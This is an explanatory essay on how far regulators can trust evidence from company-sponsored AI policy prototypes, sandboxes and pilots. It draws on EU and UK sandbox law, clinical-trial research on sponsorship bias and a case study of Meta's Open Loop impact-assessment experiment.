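# How much regulators should trust evidence from company-sponsored AI policy experiments

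## What company-sponsored AI policy experiments are

A company-sponsored AI policy experiment is a trial of a rule or product whose findings go to the people who write or enforce the rules. The sponsor is a company with an interest in the result that pays for, designs, runs or supplies some of the work. Regulators need this evidence because companies have most of the AI systems, the engineers who understand them and the records of what went wrong. But regulators also have reason to be careful with it, since the sponsor often stands to gain or lose depending on the result.

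An official drafting a rule on software that screens job applicants might receive two company-sponsored reports. The draft rule would require companies to document how they test such software for errors. The first report comes from a group of AI companies that paid a consultancy to try the draft on twelve volunteer firms, and the consultancy found the rule unworkable. The second comes from a software company that ran its own screening product for four months while a regulator observed. The company received no serious complaints, so it argues that the product is safe and asks for a waiver. Even if every figure is genuine, the value of each report as evidence depends on how the trial was run, what the sponsor did in it and what it could show.

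### Prototypes, sandboxes and pilots

A policy prototype is a draft or trial version of a rule that volunteer organisations try out before a government adopts it, or while a government is revising it. The organisers write the text or borrow it from a bill, then recruit companies. Over weeks or months, each company applies the text to one of its own products, for instance by writing the risk assessment the draft requires. The companies answer questionnaires and take part in interviews or workshops. The organisers then report where the text confused people, what compliance cost and which changes they recommend. No regulator has to take part, and the trial changes nobody's legal duties. Meta's Open Loop programme is a well-known series of such prototypes.

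A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a regulator lets selected firms test products for a limited time under supervision, sometimes with rules waived. The UK government's pamphlet *Regulatory Sandboxes* (July 2026) includes "certain regulatory requirements temporarily modified" in its definition. The definition in the European Union's AI Act has no such element, and the Act offers narrower relief. Under the marked-up statute in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that keeps to its agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith pays no administrative fines for infringing the Act, but it remains liable for damage to third parties.

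To enter an EU sandbox, a company applies to the authority, which judges the application against published criteria. The two then agree on a sandbox plan that sets out objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. While the company develops or tests its system, the authority advises and supervises, and it can suspend the test if it finds a significant risk with no effective mitigation. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company tested and learned.

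In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, runs an AI sandbox. According to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page, applications for the second group opened on 5 May 2026 and closed on 1 June. The regulator chose 21 organisations from 199 applicants and gave them access from 13 July to 31 December. It scheduled a showcase for late November, where participants would present their work to industry, regulators and technology companies. Participants work in a secure cloud environment and can use synthetic datasets, which are artificial records that resemble real financial ones. A firm that measures a fraud-detection rate on synthetic records learns something about its product but has not yet tested it on actual fraudsters. Taking part does not mean the FCA has approved a product.

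Supervised pilots come later in a product's life. The company uses the product on real people or in a live market while a regulator watches. The FCA has a separate service for this, AI Live Testing, which it says is for firms that are further along in development and ready to use AI. Pilots and sandboxes overlap, since some sandboxes include live tests.

EU law also allows pilots outside any sandbox, under Article 60 of the AI Act. They concern "high-risk" systems, the class with the heaviest duties, which includes software for hiring. The steps are these:

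1. The company writes a testing plan and submits it to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale.
2. The authority approves the plan or refuses it. If it has not answered within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not recognise tacit approval.
3. The company registers the test and, outside some law enforcement cases, obtains the informed consent of the people involved.
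4. The test runs for up to six months, with one possible extension of six more. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and must report serious incidents.
5. The company notifies the authority of the final outcomes.

The authority may demand information and inspect without warning, but the company and any business using the system in the test handle day-to-day oversight through suitably qualified staff. One company can therefore plan, run and oversee the pilot and report its results.

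### What the company does

"Company-funded" is a loose description, because money is only one way to influence a trial. A company can take any of seven roles, and each gives it control over something different:

- As author of the rule under test, it chooses the wording. A harsh draft will fail more easily than a mild one.
- As funder, it decides whether the experiment happens at all, how long it lasts and whether there is a second one.
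- As recruiter, it decides whom to invite.
- As supplier of computing or tools, it shapes what participants can build and what building it appears to cost.
- As the tested firm, it provides the product and usually the records of how the product behaved.
- As analyst, it turns interviews and logs into findings.
- As publisher, it settles what the public sees, when, and under what headline.

One company may fill all seven roles, or only one. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, is a supplier in the FCA's sandbox. Under the programme announced in 2025, participants could use Nvidia's computing hardware and its AI Enterprise software. In July 2026 the FCA confirmed that the second group would still have access to both, as well as a platform from the company NayaOne, and that Anthropic would add its Claude models, including the programming tool Claude Code. The FCA judges the applications itself,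 against its own criteria.

These suppliers have a commercial interest, since a firm that builds a product on their tools may keep buying them. They have less influence on the evidence than a sponsor who picks the participants or writes up the findings. Their influence would matter most for questions of cost, because a firm that gets computing through the programme may misjudge what the same system would cost to run outside it. A good result with one supplier's tools also may not carry over to another's.

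A regulator runs a public sandbox and is accountable for it, so the sandbox is not company-funded in the usual sense. (The FCA is funded by fees from the firms it regulates, but those fees are compulsory and give firms no say in a trial.) However, the evidence from a public sandbox often comes from the firms being tested. The FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) describes a clear example from outside AI. The regulator gathered firms that intend to issue stablecoins, digital tokens that hold a steady value against a currency, to test how proposed requirements could work in practice and to supply evidence for policy. The sandbox thus served as a policy prototype, and the evidence came from companies that would have to follow the resulting rules. Their evidence may be excellent, since few others have tried to run such a business under the draft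 requirements. But they still have an interest in the outcome.

In 2026, 37% of applications to the FCA's Regulatory Sandbox and its advice service, Innovation Pathways, involved AI, up from 31% the year before. Working closely with the industry can gradually lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests or adopts the outlook of the industry it oversees, at the public's expense. A sandbox gives selected firms a regulator's time and attention that consumers and rejected applicants do not get, though this does not prove capture.

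### Five different claims

The first report on the official's desk calls the rule "unworkable", which could mean that firms did not understand it, that they could not comply, or that complying cost more than they wished to pay. An experiment can support one of these claims without bearing on the others.

A rule is clear if people who read it separately agree on what it requires. Organisers can test this by giving several firms the same case and comparing their answers. Volunteer firms are good sources of evidence on clarity because their confusion suggests that the rule is unclear, though a firm that dislikes a rule may report more confusion than the rule warrants.

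A rule is feasible if firms can comply with the methods, data and staff they have or could get. If one ordinary firm complies, the rule is feasible for at least that kind of firm. A firm's failure is weaker evidence, because the cause may be the rule itself, a short deadline or a lack of effort on a voluntary task.

Cost claims state how much money or staff time a firm spends on compliance. The figure depends on what the firm would have spent anyway and on whether it includes the one-off expense of learning a new procedure.

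A prototype can establish that twelve firms filled in the new documents, but not whether the rule achieves its aim. In the official's case, the aim is that fewer suitable applicants lose a job to a software error. Testing that would require comparing what happens to applicants with and without the rule, which interviews with compliance staff cannot show.

The fifth claim is about a product instead of a rule, and holds that the product is safe, or safe enough for a waiver. The size of the trial limits what anyone can conclude about this. If a system handles 300 independent cases and causes no serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be about 1 in 100. At that rate, a trial of 300 cases would show no serious harm about one time in twenty, but a product that screened a million applicants would seriously harm about ten thousand of them. The second report's four quiet months therefore mean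 little until the official knows how many people the software screened and whether applicants it wrongly rejected could find out and complain.

### How accurate figures can mislead

Suppose the first report accurately finds that its twelve volunteers spent an average of 400 staff hours each on the new documentation. Staff hours are the outcome measure, the quantity an experiment records to judge success. They can support a claim about cost but not one about wrongly rejected applicants.

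The comparator is what an experiment tests a rule or product against, which may be the option of changing nothing. If firms already spend 300 hours on paperwork their customers demand, and a rule adds 100 hours, comparing the rule with no paperwork makes its burden look like 400 hours, four times the actual increase.

Selection bias arises when the participants differ from those to whom the official will apply the result. If all twelve volunteers are large firms with legal departments, a company of five people could find the same task much harder. The volunteers could also be firms with an old grievance against the ministry. Selection bias can make the task look easier or harder than it would be for other firms, and adding more volunteers of the same sort will not remove it.

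Sponsorship bias is a systematic shift of results or conclusions towards what the sponsor would prefer, whether or not anyone intends it. It can arise from ordinary choices like those above. A sponsor who thinks the rule is pointless will see "no paperwork" as a natural baseline, perhaps sincerely. It can also arise from selective reporting, publishing some results, measures or whole studies and withholding others because of what they show. The usual protection is preregistration, a public, dated record of the question, measures and analysis, made before anyone knows the results.

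A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a claim. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a sponsor's experiments would find a rule unworkable 90% of the time when it is unworkable, and 60% of the time when it is fine. The ratio is 90 to 60, or 1.5. An official who began with even odds should then be only 60% confident that the rule is unworkable. If the experiments gave a false alarm only 10% of the time, the same finding would justify 90% confidence.

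### The legal position in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have a national AI sandbox working by 2 August 2027. The deadline was originally 2 August 2026, the date given in much of the older guidance, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it back a year. The law firm Cooley notes that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. A country can also meet the requirement by joining an existing sandbox that gives it equivalent coverage.

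Most of the scheme is set out in four articles. Article 57 requires member states to set up sandboxes and sets the basic terms for taking part. Article 58 leaves the detailed arrangements to the European Commission, which must ensure fair criteria, an answer to applicants within three months and, as a rule, free access for small firms. Article 59 allows certain projects in the public interest to reuse personal data in a sandbox. Article 60 governs tests outside sandboxes, and the Omnibus extended it to AI in some regulated products. The Omnibus also allowed the Commission's AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox and added Article 60a, which allows member states to permit live tests for a further group of products.

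The high-risk rules now start later too. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will have only four months before the first of those dates, and the authority may spend three of them considering an application. Such a sandbox could produce little evidence in time to change the rules before they take effect.

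More sandboxes may follow in other fields. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a non-binding Council Recommendation on common principles for sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, reads the proposal as "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification".

Britain has no dedicated AI statute, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want international agreement on safeguards first. The FCA runs its sandboxes within existing financial regulation. The government plans to go further. It announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, and in July it said it would seek the bill's sandbox powers. These would let ministers temporarily modify or switch off legislation for approved firms testing in the live market, and make the change permanent if the tests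 go well. An earlier proposal for an AI Growth Lab, summarised in the law firm RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*, would have ruled out changes to some protections, including consumer protection, health and safety, and workers' rights.

Under such powers, a company's trial could become the basis for a lasting change in the law for everyone, so weak evidence would do more damage than in a sandbox that only helps one firm comply. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified a related weakness when it listed independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI.

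In the United States, the main federal proposal is the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025. It would let a company apply through the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver or modification of federal rules that stand in the way of an AI product. Each waiver or modification would last two years and could be renewed. The Center for American Progress criticizes the bill as "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation*.

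Some states have set up their own programs. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created an office that can agree to give a company temporary regulatory relief while it tests a product. A Texas law passed in 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026 lets approved companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the usual licences. The companies must write their own quarterly reports on how their systems perform and send them to the state.

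## How sponsorship affects results in clinical trials

Medicine has the best measurements of how results differ when a company tests something it hopes to sell. For decades, drug companies have paid for clinical trials, which test treatments on patients. Governments, universities and charities have paid for trials of similar treatments, so researchers can compare company-funded trials with the others across thousands of trials.

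### How often sponsored trials favour the sponsor

The usual starting point is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. The reviewers gathered 75 papers, each of which compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. They pooled the figures where the papers had measured the same thing.

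The comparisons are risk ratios. Each is the share of sponsored studies with some feature, divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The 95% interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Feature | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on the drug's benefits favour the sponsor | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
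| Results on harms favour the sponsor | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 out of every 100 independent trials favour the drug under test, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 out of every 100 sponsored trials would do so, with an interval of about 58 to 69. That is about 14 extra favourable trials. An official with one favourable sponsored trial cannot tell whether it is one of the 14 or one of the 50 that would have been favourable anyway. Even the extra 14 may be correct, since companies might test better drugs. The ratio is an average and cannot hold in every field, because where 80 of 100 independent trials were favourable, it would predict 102 favourable sponsored trials out of 100.

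The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the proceedings of an American workshop, mistakenly reports the same finding as "about 30 times more likely" instead of about 30% more likely.

The ratio of 0.83 compares how often results and conclusions agreed in sponsored and independent studies. Results are what the researchers measured, and conclusions are what they wrote about it. If the two agreed in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. Someone who reads only the conclusions of a sponsored study is therefore more likely to misunderstand it than someone who also reads the results.

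Standard quality checks do not explain the gap. Reviewers of medical evidence routinely ask whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, hid the assignments in advance, kept track of patients and reported the outcomes they had planned to report. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies on any of these. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who receives which treatment. But these checks mostly test whether researchers answered their question properly, and a company can choose a question that suits it. For example, a trial can compare a good dose of one drug with a bad dose of another and still assign patients perfectly at random.

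### How a well-run trial can favour one drug

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues examined company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. They took 30 abstracts and replaced the drug names with "Drug A" and "Drug B". Two physicians who did not know who had paid for each trial then judged which drug each abstract favoured, and in 27 of the 30 they chose the sponsor's drug.

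Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid. Olanzapine tended to beat risperidone in trials funded by Lilly, which makes olanzapine, and to lose in trials funded by Janssen, which makes risperidone. Two physicians judged which drug had come out ahead, and they never disagreed. The pattern also held among the 21 abstracts that had passed peer review, 19 of which favoured the sponsor.

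Heres and colleagues then read the full reports to look for causes. Doses were a common problem. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses caused more side effects without more benefit. Some trials by risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 milligrams, while competitors' trials consistently used more, in some cases up to 12. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, although 20 was the most effective dose.

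The dosing schedule can affect a trial's result as much as the dose. Doctors must raise the dose of some antipsychotics in steps but can start others at full strength. In a short trial, a drug that needs a slow start has less time to work. The choice of patients can also put a drug at a disadvantage. Risperidone had been on the market for more than five years when researchers tested several newer drugs against it, so some patients might already have tried it without success. Few reports said whether researchers had excluded these patients.

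Companies also decide what counts as success. Some trials tested only whether a drug was not much worse than its rival. In two of them, a drug could pass with just over 60% of the rival's effect. A company can also choose a measure on which it expects its drug to do better. If its drug is known to cause little weight gain, it can run a trial that compares weight gain on that drug with weight gain on one known to cause a lot. The result would be accurate, but doctors would learn little from it.

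Finally, the way a trial is written up can favour the sponsor's drug. Some reports described favourable results in detail but put unfavourable ones in a brief sentence at the end, or left them out. Others gave statistical tests for the rival drug's side effects but not for those of the sponsor's drug. If one method of handling patients who dropped out showed no difference between the drugs, a report could feature another method that showed one.

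Heres and colleagues could not prove that any of these choices changed a result, because nobody had rerun the trials without them. They described most of the problems as subtle and did not think the sponsors had meant to mislead. Still, sponsors have many opportunities to make such choices. Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane reviewers, told the National Academies workshop that in a sample of 200 industry-funded drug trials, the sponsor took part in the design of 92%, the data analysis of 73% and the reporting of 87%.

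### The same drugs under different sponsors

Counting favorable results doesn't measure how much sponsorship changes a drug's apparent benefit. Cochrane found 19 papers on that question, but they differed too much to combine. The economist Oostrom (2024) studied it more directly in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by comparing trials of exactly the same drugs under different sponsors.

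For example, Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for trials comparing it with Prozac, a best-seller from Eli Lilly. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All 17 trials assigned patients at random and kept both patients and assessors from knowing who took which drug.

Oostrom extended this comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For antidepressants, the outcome was the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, usually after eight weeks. The calculation has three steps, which the antidepressant paroxetine illustrates:

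1. In trials with the maker's involvement, 47% of patients on paroxetine improved, against 31% on a placebo, a dummy pill. The drug's advantage was 16 percentage points.
2. In trials without it, 25% improved on paroxetine and 23% on the placebo, an advantage of 2 points.
3. The difference between the two advantages, 14 points, is the estimated effect of sponsorship for this comparison.

Across all the drug pairs, sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations to a drug's measured advantage, about half the average advantage of 0.35. Standard deviations measure spread, and using them as the unit made it possible to combine results from different rating scales. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in its trial, when the average likelihood was 39%.

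The effect of sponsorship depended on who funded the other trials. It was 0.16 when company trials were compared with trials that had no industry funding, and 0.25 when rival companies had funded all the trials, probably because each company had an interest in a different winner. The gap between two rivals' findings therefore exaggerates how far either one is from a neutral result.

Much of the sponsorship effect seems to come from companies leaving some of their trials unpublished. When Oostrom added 77 unpublished trials to the data, the effect shrank by 20%. The true number of missing trials is probably much larger, since only 23% of a set of registered antidepressant trials had results in the data. The effect falls by about half if each known unpublished trial represents four, and by about 90% if companies ran four trials for every one in the whole dataset. These figures assume that the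 missing trials resemble the unpublished ones that researchers have found, so the range of 20% to 90% is rough.

Differences in trial design that Oostrom could observe, such as dose, length and patients' age, explained only about 4% of the effect. This seems to conflict with the causes Heres and colleagues listed, but the estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from minus 38% to 45%. The method also compares only trials of the same drugs, so it excludes one of the main tricks, choosing a weak rival drug. Some features, such as how closely staff monitored patients, were not in the data. Still, the effect barely changed among trials that used the same dose, which weakens the case that doses explain much of the bias in general.

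Most of the evidence comes from trials of antidepressants. For antipsychotics, the drugs that Heres and colleagues studied, the sponsor's drug gained in nine of twelve comparisons, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

### Innocent explanations

Company-sponsored trials might get favourable results more often because companies have better drugs. A company that has seen promising early results has good reason to pay for more trials, and those trials should do better than average. Oostrom found that the drugs companies funded were more effective than those funded by governments and universities, and that companies tested them against weaker competitors. Both practices can inflate a simple count of favourable trials, including Cochrane's, but they can't explain the 0.17, which comes from comparisons of the same drug against the same competitor.

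Timing might explain part of the sponsorship effect. A drug can do well by chance in its early trials, which its maker usually funds, and less well later when others test it. When Oostrom allowed for how long each drug had been on the market, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.14. It was about 0.15 when the comparison included only trials run after the drug was approved.

Another innocent explanation is that company trials are bigger and better run. Heres and colleagues said that company trials were often of higher quality than independent ones, and credited the companies' data management, regular audits and knowledge of the drug. Independent trials in their sample had as few as nine patients per group. A large trial is more likely to detect a real benefit, so if researchers count statistically significant results as favourable, sponsored trials will have favourable results more often even if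 nobody has done anything wrong.

A dental study shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain After Third Molar* (Rufato, Prado and colleagues, 2026) examined 430 trials of painkillers after wisdom-tooth surgery and found no statistically significant link between sponsorship and positive results. Of the sponsored trials, 87% had a significant result, compared with 78% of the unsponsored ones. The difference is in the usual direction, but it may be due to chance or to trial size, since the median sponsored trial had 199 patients and the median unsponsored one had 60. Sponsored trials were also more likely to include a placebo (88% against 58%), which is usually easier to beat than another painkiller. Of all the trials, 42% did not report their funding, so some sponsored trials were probably in the wrong group or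 in neither.

Oostrom measured how well the drugs worked, not just whether their benefit was statistically significant. The effect of sponsorship was still 0.16 after controlling for the number of patients and other features of the trials, so trial size does not explain it. But the effect fell to 0.10 when large trials were given more weight, which suggests that sponsorship may make less difference in large trials than in small ones.

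Whether a company pays for a trial may matter less than whether it can influence the trial. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies that had compared similar trials with different funding, 2,725 trials in all, and found no clear difference overall. The paper then split the studies into two groups, as planned from the start. Studies that looked only at whether a company had paid found no exaggeration of benefits, while those that looked at whether the company could influence the trial found that benefits were exaggerated by 12% on average, with an interval from 3% to 21%. For instance, if independent trials found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, trials open to the company's influence would show a cut of about 30%.

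This split would be useful to regulators if it held up, but it rests on only eight studies, and Nejstgaard and colleagues called for confirmation. A larger project by many of the same researchers has so far produced only a preliminary answer. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2022) describes a database of 4,936 trials from 17 sources. In the largest source, commercially funded trials exaggerated benefits by 10% (interval 4% to 16%), so funding alone may matter after all.

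*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* offers some evidence that results favour sponsors more often when sponsors have a greater share of control. They did so in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The trials tested different treatments, though, so the gap may instead arise because companies shared the cost of the less promising ones.

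The philosopher Roig-Loscertales (2025), in *¿Hay un sesgo de financiación en la investigación biomédica?*, rejects the idea of a "funding bias". Roig-Loscertales argues that a bias in medical research is a systematic error, and that anyone who alleges one should identify its cause and prove that it distorts results. On this view, funding meets neither requirement, so reviewers should look for specific flaws in each trial and not stigmatise research because it is privately funded. Roig-Loscertales adds that companies often follow transparency rules at least as well as public funders do.

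This is a good argument against rejecting a study just because a company paid for it, but a weaker one for ignoring sponsorship. Oostrom's study does identify unpublished trials as a likely cause, and inspecting the published ones would not reveal this. The published trials could mislead as a group even if each one were accurate.

The remaining evidence is stronger on the direction of the bias than on its size. The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, part of an international guideline for planning trials, states that industry funding is associated with more favourable conclusions. It describes the evidence for larger measured benefits as less certain, and leaves open whether funding itself matters less than the funder's influence. Oostrom's comparisons make it hard to attribute the whole association to better drugs, at least for antidepressants. The size of the bias varies widely by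 field and method, and may be close to zero in some fields.

### What carries over to AI policy experiments

The causes of sponsorship bias carry over to AI policy experiments more easily than the figures from drug trials do, because none of the design choices that Heres and colleagues described depends on chemistry. Testing a harsh draft of a rule is much like giving a rival's drug at too high a dose. Ending the test after six weeks, before staff have got used to the new paperwork, is like ending a drug trial before a slow-acting drug can take effect.

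The direction of sponsorship bias is harder to work out in AI policy experiments than in medicine. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to work, whereas an AI company may want a strict rule to look unworkable, a mild rule to look sufficient or its own product to look safe. The official with the two reports on hiring software should therefore first ask what result each sponsor wanted. Here, each finding suits its sponsor. If the first report had found the rule easy to follow, sponsorship would be a much weaker reason to doubt it.

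Medical research also gives regulators some reason to consider a sponsor's role in a study as well as its funding. But hiring an outside firm to write the report may not help much. The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a study of 190 trials in which researchers' financial ties to companies were associated with positive results, even after accounting for who funded the trial. A consultancy that depends on AI companies for work has a similar tie, even if no company edits its report.

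Regulators may need to treat conclusions with even more care in AI policy than in medicine. A drug trial usually produces a main figure that readers can check against the conclusion, while the interviews and questionnaires of a policy prototype leave more room for interpretation. In the first report, to get from the result of 400 staff hours to the conclusion "unworkable", someone had to decide how many hours would be too many.

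Drug trials show this bias despite safeguards that most policy prototypes lack. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register trials in advance. Trials normally have a control group given a placebo or another treatment. Drug regulators can examine data on individual patients instead of relying on the company's summary. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guideline on reporting trials, asks researchers to state exactly what the funder did in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. A typical prototype has no public register entry, no control group and no regulator checking the raw answers, so its sponsor has more freedom than a drug company to influence the results.

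That does not prove the bias is larger in AI. A drug company can run several trials and publish the best ones, which may be the main source of bias in antidepressant research. Policy prototypes are rarer, and they are harder to hide because a dozen outside firms know about each one. The sponsors may also care less about the result. Oostrom found larger sponsorship effects for drugs that sold more, and a company with little at stake in a rule has less reason to push for a particular finding.

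An official should not apply Cochrane's figure of 1.27 to an AI report, because it compares sponsored trials with independent ones, and AI policy has too few independent prototypes for a similar comparison. The figure is also an average for drugs and devices, and the effect of sponsorship can be very different in other industries. Bero told the National Academies workshop that reviews sponsored by the tobacco industry were far more likely than others to conclude that second-hand smoke was harmless. In the dental trials, any effect was too small to detect. Nobody has shown which of these the effect in AI companies' experiments is closer to.

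## Who chose the question and the comparison

Since nobody has a reliable figure for sponsorship bias in AI policy, an official has to judge each experiment by its design. A good way to begin is to find out who made seven decisions:

1. the question
2. the text of the rule
3. the comparator
4. the outcome measures
5. the analysis
6. the recommendations
7. what to publish

For each decision, the official notes who made it and whether anyone outside the sponsor could have overruled it. The acknowledgements and methods pages usually contain much of this information. The official can also search for the sponsor's earlier lobbying. Companies often publish their responses to government consultations, and a response that predates the experiment shows which answer the sponsor wanted.

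The question and the comparison matter most because they limit what an experiment can find. If a company tests whether firms can follow a certain procedure, it may accurately find that they can, but this doesn't tell regulators whether another rule would protect people better. Drug companies get a similar advantage when they test their drug against a weak alternative.

In the first report on the official's desk, the sponsors tested the official's own draft rule, so they could not make it harsher than it was. But they chose the question, which was whether firms found the rule workable.

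### Open Loop

Facebook, now Meta, started Open Loop to run policy prototypes. Open Loop's first experiment took place in Europe in 2020. In the United States, it tested federal guidance on managing AI risks, and the first phase involved 40 companies, according to its *Generative AI Risk Management*. Open Loop has also run programmes in Singapore, Mexico, India, Brazil and Uruguay, and one on the EU's AI Act.

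*How we work*, from Meta's Open Loop, describes an ideal group of partners in which regulators give strategic guidance, academics supply expertise, civil society groups speak for people affected by technology, and companies test the rule. When the organisers first analyse the problem, one of their tasks is to pick out requirements that "look unclear, technically unfeasible and costly". This is a good way to find rules that are too demanding for companies, but the list of tasks does not include looking for requirements that are too weak. Later steps cover whether a rule meets its goals and how it affects different groups, so the method could expose a weak rule, but the organisers are less likely to choose one as the starting point.

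### What Facebook wanted in 2020

In early 2020, the European Commission published a White Paper with its first ideas for an AI law. An AI system would count as high-risk if a company used it in a listed sector, such as healthcare or transport, and in a way likely to create significant risks. High-risk systems would need a conformity assessment, a check that they met the law's requirements, before deployment.

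In June 2020, Facebook's *Collaborating on the future of AI governance in the EU* objected to prior checks by regulators or outside auditors, arguing that they could overburden developers and harm innovation. Facebook preferred to let companies assess their own risks, with regulators stepping in if a company did this badly or failed to reduce the risks it found. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already takes this approach to risky uses of personal data. Facebook called its version an Automated Decision Impact Assessment.

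In its *Submission to the Consultation on the "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* (2020), the digital rights group Access Now asked for compulsory human rights impact assessments, public registers of AI systems, and bans on uses incompatible with fundamental rights, such as biometric mass surveillance. Open Loop could therefore have compared several approaches when it began its experiment in September, but it tested only Facebook's.

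### Four weeks with ten start-ups

Facebook designed and ran the experiment with Considerati, a consulting firm. In the full account, *AI Impact Assessment*, Andrade and Kontschieder (2021) say the idea came from Facebook's response to the Commission.

The organisers and other Open Loop members turned Facebook's idea into a prototype law. Before deploying an automated decision-making system, a company would have to consider its risks to people's rights and freedoms. If it thought a high risk was likely, it would write an impact assessment that, at a minimum, described the system, assessed the training data and the risks, and set out the measures it would take against those risks. It would have to consult a regulator before launch only if a high risk remained.

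Ten start-ups agreed to take part. They included Feedzai, which detects bank fraud; RiAtlas, which monitors patients at home; Rogervoice, which turns phone calls into text for deaf people; and Reface, which makes an app that swaps faces in photos and videos. Each company chose which of its own AI applications to assess, but Allegro.ai, which supplies tools to AI developers, assessed a hypothetical application that a customer might build. Reface and Unbabel took part only in the first week, so at most eight companies did the main task.

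The test had four stages of a week each:

1. The companies read the prototype law and answered questions about its main terms.
2. They carried out a simplified impact assessment, with only the law to guide them.
3. They reported how it had gone, including whether the requirements were clear and useful.
4. They received a playbook, which contained a ten-step method, a list of values that AI can affect, a classification of harms and examples of ways to reduce risk. They then said how it would have changed their assessment.

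The companies answered surveys through a smartphone app, where they could also send audio, video and diagrams. At a closing workshop, they discussed the early findings with policymakers, academics and others from industry. Nobody enforced the law, and the companies did only a high-level version of the task, since a thorough risk assessment can take from three months to over a year.

### What the start-ups found

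The companies said they understood the law, but only half were confident they could comply using the legal text alone. Some of their feedback was specific and useful. The law gave most of the duties to the "user", meaning the company deploying the system, but people in the industry normally use that word for the customer. Allegro.ai could not tell whether it counted as a developer, a user or neither. Some companies thought a list of examples of high-risk uses was complete.

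When the companies looked for risks, most concentrated on technical faults, such as biased training data or poor accuracy. They paid less attention to how their systems might harm people and society, for instance by weakening people's control over their own choices. Andrade and Kontschieder note that the companies were in effect using a narrower definition of high risk than the law does.

The playbook helped with this. After reading it, Evo, which makes pricing software, realised that its product might affect shoppers' freedom of choice. RiAtlas saw that insurers could use its health data to set the terms of people's policies. Rogervoice noticed that its software might work less well for some accents and age groups because it had less voice data from them. All the participants said they would change their assessments.

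Before they saw the playbook, the companies had taken some of its ten steps. All had described their system and considered its impact on people, but only 60% had looked for conflicts between values, and 40% had assessed the consequences of their safeguards. Every figure for the ten steps is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that only five companies answered and that each accounts for 20 percentage points.

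The companies' most common estimate was that an impact assessment would take between 5 and 50 hours, but they had done only a simplified version. All of them would involve both legal and technical staff, and some would also need outside lawyers. Andrade and Kontschieder found no sign that the task would overburden the participants, particularly those already doing similar assessments under the GDPR.

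### Where the conclusions go further than the results

Andrade and Kontschieder list four things companies had to do for the law to achieve its aim: identify risks, judge how serious they were, propose measures against them, and judge whether those measures were enough. The companies identified risks and proposed measures, but most did not judge how serious the risks were, and many were unsure how to judge whether their measures were enough.

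At one point, Andrade and Kontschieder describe the law on its own as "only partly successful". They later conclude that it was successful overall because the companies had met "the most important requirements", but they had not ranked the four requirements when introducing them. The more favourable verdict depends on a ranking they seem to have made after seeing the results. Cochrane found something similar in medicine, where the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of unsponsored studies.

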